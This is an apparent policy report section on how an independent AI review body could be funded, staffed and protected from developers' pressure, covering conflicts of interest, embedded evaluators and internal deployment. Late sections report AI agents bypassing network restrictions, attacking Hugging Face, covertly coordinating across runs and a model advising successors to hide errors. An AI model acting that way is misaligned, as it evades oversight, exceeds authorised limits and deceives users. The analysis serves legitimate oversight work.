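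The Institute's experience suggests that who contributes can matter more than how many do. If five AI companies funded the body, they would all prefer quick and lenient reviews. Having their investors contribute too, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would spread the cost but might not change that preference, since investors also profit from a successful launch. Insurers that have to pay for accidents would be a better counterweight.

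### Which protections matter most

Mandatory contributions matter most for a body that reviews frontier models, because so few companies build them. The PCAOB could lose any one contributor with little effect on its budget, but a voluntary AI fund with two large contributors could suddenly lose half its income if one withdrew. More contributors would help, but lawmakers can't create more frontier developers, and charging small companies heavily to make the fund less dependent on large ones would give the large ones a competitive advantage.

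Once the fee is compulsory, outside approval of the budget becomes the main weakness. Such approval helps keep the fund from wasting money or charging too much, but the approving body can weaken the reviewers more easily than any contributor could, as the SEC's influence over the PCAOB shows. A statute could limit this power by setting the fee formula for at least five years, requiring published reasons for any cut below it, and barring the approving body from setting the reviewers' pay. A president could still appoint lenient people, and the PCAOB's enforcement fell before its budget did.

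Reserves matter most where the fund can't compel anyone to pay. They allow the body to finish an unpopular review and find new contributors, but they can't save it if it loses its income permanently. They need to be set aside before the first review, and neither the companies nor the approving body should be able to control them.

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have only three founding members and could not compel payment. If they shared the bill equally, losing one would cut its income by a third. Asking all three to deposit two years' funding before the Authority examines their first model would be a simple way to make a later departure less threatening.

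## Who would staff the body

Even with two years' funding in reserve, the Standards Authority would have to recruit people who know how to test a frontier model. Most of these people work or have worked for the developers, or own shares in them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. Many evaluators also share social circles with developers' employees and think about AI's risks in similar ways, so an evaluator with no financial stake can still overlook the same risks a developer would.

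### Pay and shares

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness to lead its work on dangerous capabilities. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000.

Developers' stock awards would be a bigger obstacle to hiring than their salaries. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. An industry-funded clearinghouse could afford high salaries. Employing 200 testers at $500,000 and 100 other staff at $200,000 would cost $120 million a year. But it has no valuable shares to offer, and paying examiners in developers' shares would defeat its purpose.

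Few new AI specialists go into government. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found that about 71% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, and 20% stayed in academia. The previous year's edition put government's share below 1%.

Some people accept lower pay because they think the work is important. Jade Leung, for example, left OpenAI and became the UK institute's chief technology officer. The pay gap may therefore select for examiners who are unusually worried about AI. Profit is less likely to sway them, but a developer could accuse them of looking for reasons to fail its model.

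### The jobs to fill

A clearinghouse that ran its own tests would need several kinds of staff:

- Test designers turn a general worry, such as a model helping a novice make a pathogen, into specific tasks with a pass mark. They also replace tasks that have leaked or become too easy.
- Cybersecurity and biology specialists judge whether a model's instructions would work in a real attack. Some would need security clearances to use classified information.
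- Engineers build the secure computers and software for the tests. They also have to get a model to show its full abilities.
- Lawyers negotiate access to models, protect trade secrets and handle appeals.
- A governing board approves the rules, appoints the director and defends the examiners when a developer complains.

Clearances would reduce the pool further, because the US government normally grants them only to citizens. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers whose work appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Well under half of those working in the United States had earned their undergraduate degrees there, though some of the others have since become citizens.

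One organisation doesn't have to employ every specialist it needs. Kalkar and colleagues would let several reviewers form a consortium or hire subcontractors, provided one of them remained accountable for the result. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join the Commerce Department's testing unit as federal employees or guest researchers. A guest usually stays on another employer's payroll, which saves the unit money but may create a conflict of interest.

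### How many people

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes and, for most of them, estimated how many government staff worked on audits. It then scaled these estimates to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

| What the government oversees | Government audit staff | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600–900 |
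| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a government that tests models itself could need hundreds of staff. They call their figures rough, and some are very rough. The nuclear estimate multiplies a few dozen people by about 50. The estimate for company accounts counts only the SEC officials who oversee the PCAOB, not the PCAOB's own staff of more than 800.

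Scaling the number of examiners by revenue has also become less useful, because a company that doubles its revenue doesn't necessarily release twice as many models. OpenAI and Anthropic now have a combined revenue run rate of about $135 billion, which would require roughly 3,900 examiners at the aviation ratio.

It makes more sense to count the work for each model, which Stein and colleagues also estimated. If the risks stay high, they expect a review to need:

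- 10 to 100 people for a month of red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model;
- 10 to 100 people for a month to test whether the model deceives people or can copy itself to other computers;
- 3 to 20 people for a month to judge the evidence.

This comes to between 23 and 220 person-months of work per model. A clearinghouse that reviewed 20 models a year would need the equivalent of about 40 to 370 full-time examiners. Including test designers, engineers and lawyers, a total staff of 100 to 500 seems plausible.

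The UK institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, near the bottom of that range. CAISI, now CAISSI, is much smaller. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton's figure was $15 million. At $200,000 per person for pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the unit in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million.

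CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns left within a week of taking office in April 2026. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions reports that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, a company it was in a dispute with. His successor, Chris Fall, had spent much of his career in government science. He resigned after three months, and the administration didn't explain why.

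If the reports about Burns are right, he lost the job over a political quarrel rather than under a rule that applied to everyone. A written rule would tell candidates in advance which ties disqualify them, but it wouldn't protect the staff from political pressure after they were hired. In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISSI officials report to two White House officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

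### How KPMG got the inspection lists

In 2015, after doing badly in PCAOB inspections, the audit firm KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an associate director at the PCAOB. Sweet brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine that year. According to prosecutors, a senior KPMG partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from.

KPMG then hired Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee. In 2016 she obtained the next list from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, and passed it to Sweet. KPMG staff reviewed the listed audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In early 2017 Wada leaked that year's list too. He was hoping for a job at KPMG and had sent his CV.

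The scheme ended when a KPMG partner learned that her audit was on the list and reported it. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. The following year, KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over the stolen lists and cheating by its staff on training exams.

An AI developer could gain even more from hiring an examiner who knew the secret tests, because it could train its model on those tests. A clearinghouse could limit the damage by showing each examiner only part of the test set, recording who opens which files, and replacing questions when someone leaves.

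### What each safeguard would prevent

Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that bars people from a review if they or an immediate relative directly own shares in the company. The rule stops examiners from judging a launch that could make them richer, but it doesn't cover shares in a rival, which may gain value if the model fails. Suppose a clearinghouse has ten cybersecurity specialists. Four own shares in OpenAI, and three others own shares in Anthropic. Six of the ten could review an OpenAI model under the narrow rule, but only three could if the rule also covered rivals.

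Examiners could sell their shares, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a large sale can bring a large tax bill. The US government lets its employees postpone the tax when ethics rules require a sale. Congress could extend this to examiners at a private clearinghouse.

A ban on selling advice addresses conflicts of interest at the firms that employ the examiners. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar ban on AI reviewers selling advice or repairs to developers they review. This would stop developers from rewarding leniency with consulting contracts and keep reviewers from testing safeguards they designed. But small review firms would lose income, and developers would lose advice from the people who understand a fault best.

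Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a reviewer and a company it reviews. After senior bank examiners leave their regulator, US law bars them for one year from working for a bank they examined. A similar rule would make it harder for a developer to reward an examiner with a job. A waiting period for people moving from a developer to the reviewer would keep new examiners from reviewing work they had recently helped produce.

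Without a waiting period, a conflict of interest can quickly become hard to manage. Matt Clifford joined Anthropic while he was chairman of ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The safeguards for this arrangement lasted five days before he resigned in September 2026, and members of Parliament asked how officials had approved it at all (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

A one-year wait would have made Sweet's 2015 list nearly worthless to KPMG, but it might not have stopped Wada, who leaked the lists while he still worked at the PCAOB. A clearinghouse would also need to require examiners to report any job talks with a company, and to take them off that company's reviews immediately.

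Fixed terms protect board members who make unpopular decisions, but only if nobody can dismiss them early without good cause. PCAOB members have five-year terms, yet the SEC replaced most of the board. Non-renewable terms would also help, since a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

If outsiders appoint the board, AI companies can't fill it with their allies. The SEC appoints the five members of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, and only two of the five may be accountants. A similar limit on former AI developers would give an AI board some technical knowledge without an industry majority.

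None of these rules would catch an independent examiner who is bad at the job. Kalkar and colleagues suggest finding such examiners with blind proficiency tests, which forensic laboratories use. Someone slips a case with a known answer into an examiner's ordinary work and checks whether the examiner gets it right.

An Anthropic experiment shows how a clearinghouse might test its examiners. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, so a clearinghouse would learn more by giving its examiners a similar model disguised as an ordinary submission. It would need a developer's help to make the model convincing, and the developer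 would have to keep the test secret.

### When a future employer wants a strict reviewer

The hope of a better job doesn't always make people lenient. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher on the companies they sued. A likely explanation is that law firms want to hire lawyers who have shown they can win. DeHaan and colleagues did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

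Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that before credit rating analysts left to work for a company they rated, they gave it better ratings than other agencies did.

The difference may come from who did the hiring. The SEC lawyers mostly joined law firms rather than the companies they had sued, while these analysts joined the companies they had judged. AI examiners would be closer to the analysts' situation, because their most likely future employers are developers whose models the clearinghouse reviews. But developers also need people who can find faults before a launch, and a strict examiner has shown that skill. A clearinghouse could keep some of this incentive to be strict by barring examiners from joining a developer they had recently reviewed but letting them join another.

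### The Authority's reported candidates

Press reports in September 2026, all based on reporting by The Information, named several people whom Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing for posts at the Standards Authority.

| Person | Post discussed | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Chief executive | Advised the Trump White House on AI; earlier a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm |
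| Arati Prabhakar | Head of the Authority | Directed the White House science office under President Biden |
| Condoleezza Rice | A leadership post | Former Secretary of State |
| David Friedberg | A leadership post | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Beth Barnes | Science adviser | Founded and runs METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models; previously worked at OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | Science adviser | Sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board; advises CAISI |

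ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 adds that the companies hadn't formally approached everyone on the list and might no longer be considering some of the people on it. By early December there was no credible report of an appointment.

The two possible science advisers have the most relevant technical experience and the closest ties to AI companies and evaluators. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so a rule that covered only personal shareholdings would miss a seat on the foundation's board. METR might seek accreditation from the Authority, and Barnes would then have to stay out of that decision.

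### Who would pay for strict rules

Strict rules make a verdict more credible but leave fewer people to reach it. The proposals differ in which cost they would accept.

Hassabis prioritizes skill, so he accepts close ties between the examiners and the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers government examiners with special pay, which would cost taxpayers more. Kalkar and colleagues want strict rules and public investment in training and certification. They would license each reviewer only for the kinds of work it can already do, so some reviews might have to wait until enough people qualify. The Cato Institute prefers to let companies choose auditors now, accepting a greater risk of conflicts of interest in return for speed.

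A clearinghouse could reduce these drawbacks by applying different rules to different jobs. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. Someone who owns shares in developers could help design a test if other people checked it, but only people without such ties would see the final question set or decide whether a model passed. The judges would also need enough technical skill to notice when the test was too easy or the evidence was incomplete, so the clearinghouse would still need a small group of people who are both expert and independent.

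## Whether review can withstand developers' pressure to release

An examiner with no financial ties to a developer can still miss a danger if the developer allows only four days for testing or withholds half the evidence. Even if she finds the danger, the developer may launch anyway. Changing who pays the examiner does little to prevent this, because a review delays the developer no matter who pays for it.

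### What a month of waiting costs

The cost of that time can be very large. As an illustration, take OpenAI's reported run rate of about $70 billion a year:

$70 billion × 30 ÷ 365 = about $5.8 billion

OpenAI would still earn most of this revenue during a 30-day review, because its older models would stay on sale. But if the new model would have added 10% to revenue, the delay would cost about $575 million, or $19 million a day. That is nearly four times the $156 million that OpenAI would pay in a year under the illustrative levy for a $300 million review body.

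The estimate is probably too high in some respects. It counts revenue rather than profit, some customers would buy a month later, and the developer may need part of the month for its own final checks. It is too low if a rival launches in the meantime and signs up customers for years.

Developers should therefore be willing to pay a lot for speed. If doubling the number of testers cost an extra $3 million and saved a week, the developer would be about $130 million better off. A well-funded clearinghouse could relieve some of the pressure by hiring more people and starting work before the developer finishes training the model. But some tests, such as a trial of whether novices can complete laboratory tasks with a model's help, take weeks however many people work on them. A reviewer who finds something alarming also needs more time, while the developer has customers waiting.

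### Why each developer may rush

Competition makes waiting harder. Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and each can either wait 30 days for a full review or launch at once. The figures are invented, apart from the $575 million above:

- Waiting costs a developer $575 million in sales.
- A developer that launches while its rival waits takes $400 million of business from the rival.
- Launching without a full review risks a serious accident. The expected cost is $500 million to the developer that launched and $300 million to its rival, since customers and regulators would become warier of both.

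The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with developer A's first.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | −575, −575 | −1,275, −100 |
| A rushes | −100, −1,275 | −800, −800 |

Whatever B does, A is $475 million better off if it rushes, and the same is true of B. So both rush and lose $800 million each, although each would have lost only $575 million if both had waited. A developer that refuses to wait alone could therefore still sincerely support a rule that made everyone wait.

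The rule needs a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from breaking it:

chance of detection × penalty > $475 million

Everyone can see when a company launches a model, so a penalty slightly above $475 million would deter an early launch. Cheating on the review itself is harder to detect. A developer could submit a less dangerous version of the model or leave out some training records. If examiners caught this one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed about $2.4 billion, though better inspections would allow a smaller one.

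The developers might also keep their word because they fear losing each other's cooperation. If one broken promise meant that both rushed from then on, the cheater would lose $225 million in each later round, and after three rounds it would have lost more than it gained by cheating. That risk won't deter a company that expects the next model to decide the race.

Different figures would change the result. If an accident would cost the developer itself more than $975 million, it would wait even when its rival rushed. If the total accident cost in the example fell below $575 million, neither company would want the rule. The table also leaves out harm to other people that the developers don't pay for, so a delay can benefit the public even when both developers would vote against it, and then only a law would make them wait. Even where both companies want to wait, a private agreement to do so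 could expose them to an antitrust suit.

Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly describe an industry in which each company can slow itself but not the others. They also cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, and it is preparing to go public. Delaying a release may therefore worry its executives more than the lost sales alone would suggest.

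Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules, in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new rule therefore permits restraint mainly when Anthropic is far enough ahead to wait without losing many customers. The change has a serious argument behind it, because a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. But a reviewer who thinks Anthropic should pause can no longer hold it to the old promise.

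### Time, access and the right to publish

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had months. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That reasonably justifies spending less time on standard tests, which a computer can repeat overnight, but it does little to justify shortening the search for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

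Kalkar and colleagues cite further complaints about very tight deadlines and restricted information about models. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, usually through private contracts. These accounts show that developers can weaken a review, but not how often they do.

The right to publish caused an open dispute in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two unnamed people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions and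 that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

The companies have secrets to protect, since an evaluator who sees how one developer trains its models could take the method to a competitor. But the same information may show why a model is dangerous, so a developer that can delete it for commercial reasons can also delete the evidence for an unwelcome finding.

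The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows how an evaluator can feel pressure without being threatened. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at the company. They spent six, over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

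METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, The Indian Express reports that they also worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is strong evidence of pressure because it comes from the evaluators themselves, who stood by their findings and had little reason to weaken confidence in them.

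A finding can also arrive too late to delay a release. METR (2026) had unusually good access to Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. It received an unredacted copy and reviewed the redactions in the public version, but it published its review in March, after Anthropic had released the model in February. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published a summary on 22 September, the day of the launch. Customers could read the summary before they bought the model, but outsiders had no time to argue for a delay.

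*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, also from September, would give developers time to fix a problem before the finding becomes public. Software companies follow a similar custom, because a published flaw helps attackers until someone patches it. If a model isn't yet on sale, the developer should also have to fix the problem before launch. Otherwise it could release the model while the finding was still confidential.

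### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee. These *embedded evaluators* can examine a model during training instead of waiting to receive a finished version a few weeks before launch.

Anthropic first named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it admitted METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the terms gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

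On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

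| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an internal risk team's; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval |
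| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; agreed models, claims and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its report, subject to redactions; can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI said the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

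Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but doesn't think they fulfil Sam Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

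The rules on interviews could prevent an assessor from learning that a review was rushed. OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may meet, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to report that managers had cut a test short therefore couldn't do so without the company knowing. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

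A developer can have a lot of control over a review even when it doesn't pay for it. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff and decides whether they get any further access they request. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. This right may be the best protection in the OpenAI agreements, because a developer that withholds evidence has to expect the public to hear about it. Readers still won't know, however, whether the withheld evidence would have revealed a problem.

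None of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a launch. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it could delay a release over safety concerns. An embedded evaluator could therefore cause a delay only by persuading people who govern the company.

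### When developers held back

Developers sometimes choose to delay a release. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each held back a model without an outside reviewer ordering them to. This is consistent with a company expecting an accident to cost it more than the delay.

Safety is a convincing explanation for Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, because a limited release gives trusted organisations time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic also had selfish reasons to be careful. A major cyberattack using its model could have led to lawsuits and spoiled a share listing, and the restriction was good publicity because it signalled to customers that the model was exceptionally powerful. Anthropic could also still earn money from the organisations it admitted. Because safety and self-interest both favoured restriction, the episode doesn't show what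 Anthropic would do if safety required it to give up nearly all of a model's revenue.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about this after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing the attack as one of 80 incidents. The suit came too late to explain the decision, but in September OpenAI's lawyers could already have seen the danger of another incident.

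Safety and liability motives are hard to separate here, because the same fault creates both risks. The fault also makes the model a worse product, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Publicity is a less likely motive, because news of a failed internal test is embarrassing. The delay was easier for OpenAI because it had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. Even so, OpenAI gave up a planned launch, so this is probably the best evidence that a leading developer will act on an unwelcome test result.

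ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was arguing then that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown, and the delay helped his case. Meta may well have found a serious fault, but Zuckerberg's account is weaker evidence than a published test result. Meta's shares have traded publicly since 2012, so a planned listing can't be the motive.

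A stock market listing can push a company toward release or toward delay. Investors want fast growth, but they also fear an accident, and they can sue if executives hid a known danger. The voluntary delays suggest that such fears can outweigh a month's sales. However, outsiders usually hear about the launches a company postponed, but not about the warnings it overruled.

### Advice, publicity and a veto

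Now suppose a reviewer has found a serious fault and the developer is determined to launch.

A developer can ignore private advice without immediate consequences, but the advice leaves a record. If the model later causes harm, victims could use that record to argue that executives knew of the danger. This possibility may persuade a cautious board to follow the advice, but it has much less influence where nobody could trace the harm to the model.

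A published finding also affects customers, insurers and investors. In the two-developer example, the gain from rushing was $475 million, or about 0.7% of a year's revenue at OpenAI's run rate. A public warning would therefore change the developer's decision if it drove away slightly less than 1% of the business. A loss of that size seems achievable when the fault threatens the customers themselves, such as an agent that deletes their files, but less likely when it would harm only other people. Customers and officials also need time to respond to the warning. Requiring developers to publish the finding a week before launch would give them that time, and would cost about $130 million in the example, much less than a month's delay.

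A binding veto works even if customers don't care, as the government's suspension of Anthropic's models did in June. A determined developer would then put pressure on the reviewer. It might claim that the new model is only an update, demand a shorter deadline, or lobby for an easier pass mark. It could also leave the body if membership is voluntary. The reviewer would know that each extra day costs the developer $19 million and that a false alarm could end her career. She might hesitate to use the veto without overwhelming evidence, which is rare for AI models.

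Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a model is only "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation. They would rather count how many decisions changed after a challenge than how many launches a reviewer stopped. This measure is sensible because a veto may have most of its effect before anyone uses it, when a developer fixes a fault to avoid a refusal. A clearinghouse could also publish this count for non-binding advice, so people could see whether developers listen to reviewers who can't compel them.

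For most faults, publishing the reviewer's findings before launch is probably enough, and it leaves the reviewer with less power to abuse. It isn't enough for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because a single careless developer could cause the harm and losing customers wouldn't undo it. A clearinghouse would need the power to stop that launch, at least temporarily.

### Models in use before anyone reviews them

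Even a perfect veto over release comes too late if the developer is already using the model internally. Companies use new models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, often well before the public gets access.

According to a United Nations panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. These incidents began before there was a release candidate, so a clearinghouse that waited for one would have had nothing to examine.

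Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the finished model can't cover such risks. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, for instance if a model secretly tampers with its successor. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't examine. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users, which makes the first reason less speculative.

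Delaying a release could even make the problem worse. The developer would lose sales while it waits, but it could still use the model internally for research. If the review takes months, the company may have built a more powerful model by the time the public gets the old one. Strict rules for release with none for internal use would give developers a reason to keep their best models internal for longer.

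Reviewers could instead examine a model before the developer lets it run unsupervised or gives it access to important systems. They could also test the company's defences. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood reported similar results at OpenAI. A few people can therefore find faults in internal safeguards within a month, at least when the company gives them access.

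Developers would object to delays at this stage too, because they could lose their lead if their research slowed. The pressure would also be harder for outsiders to see, since a company doesn't announce when it starts using a model internally. Transluce may study at least one internal-only model at OpenAI, but its agreement bars it from publishing those results. The public won't learn what Transluce found unless OpenAI releases the model or discloses the problem itself.
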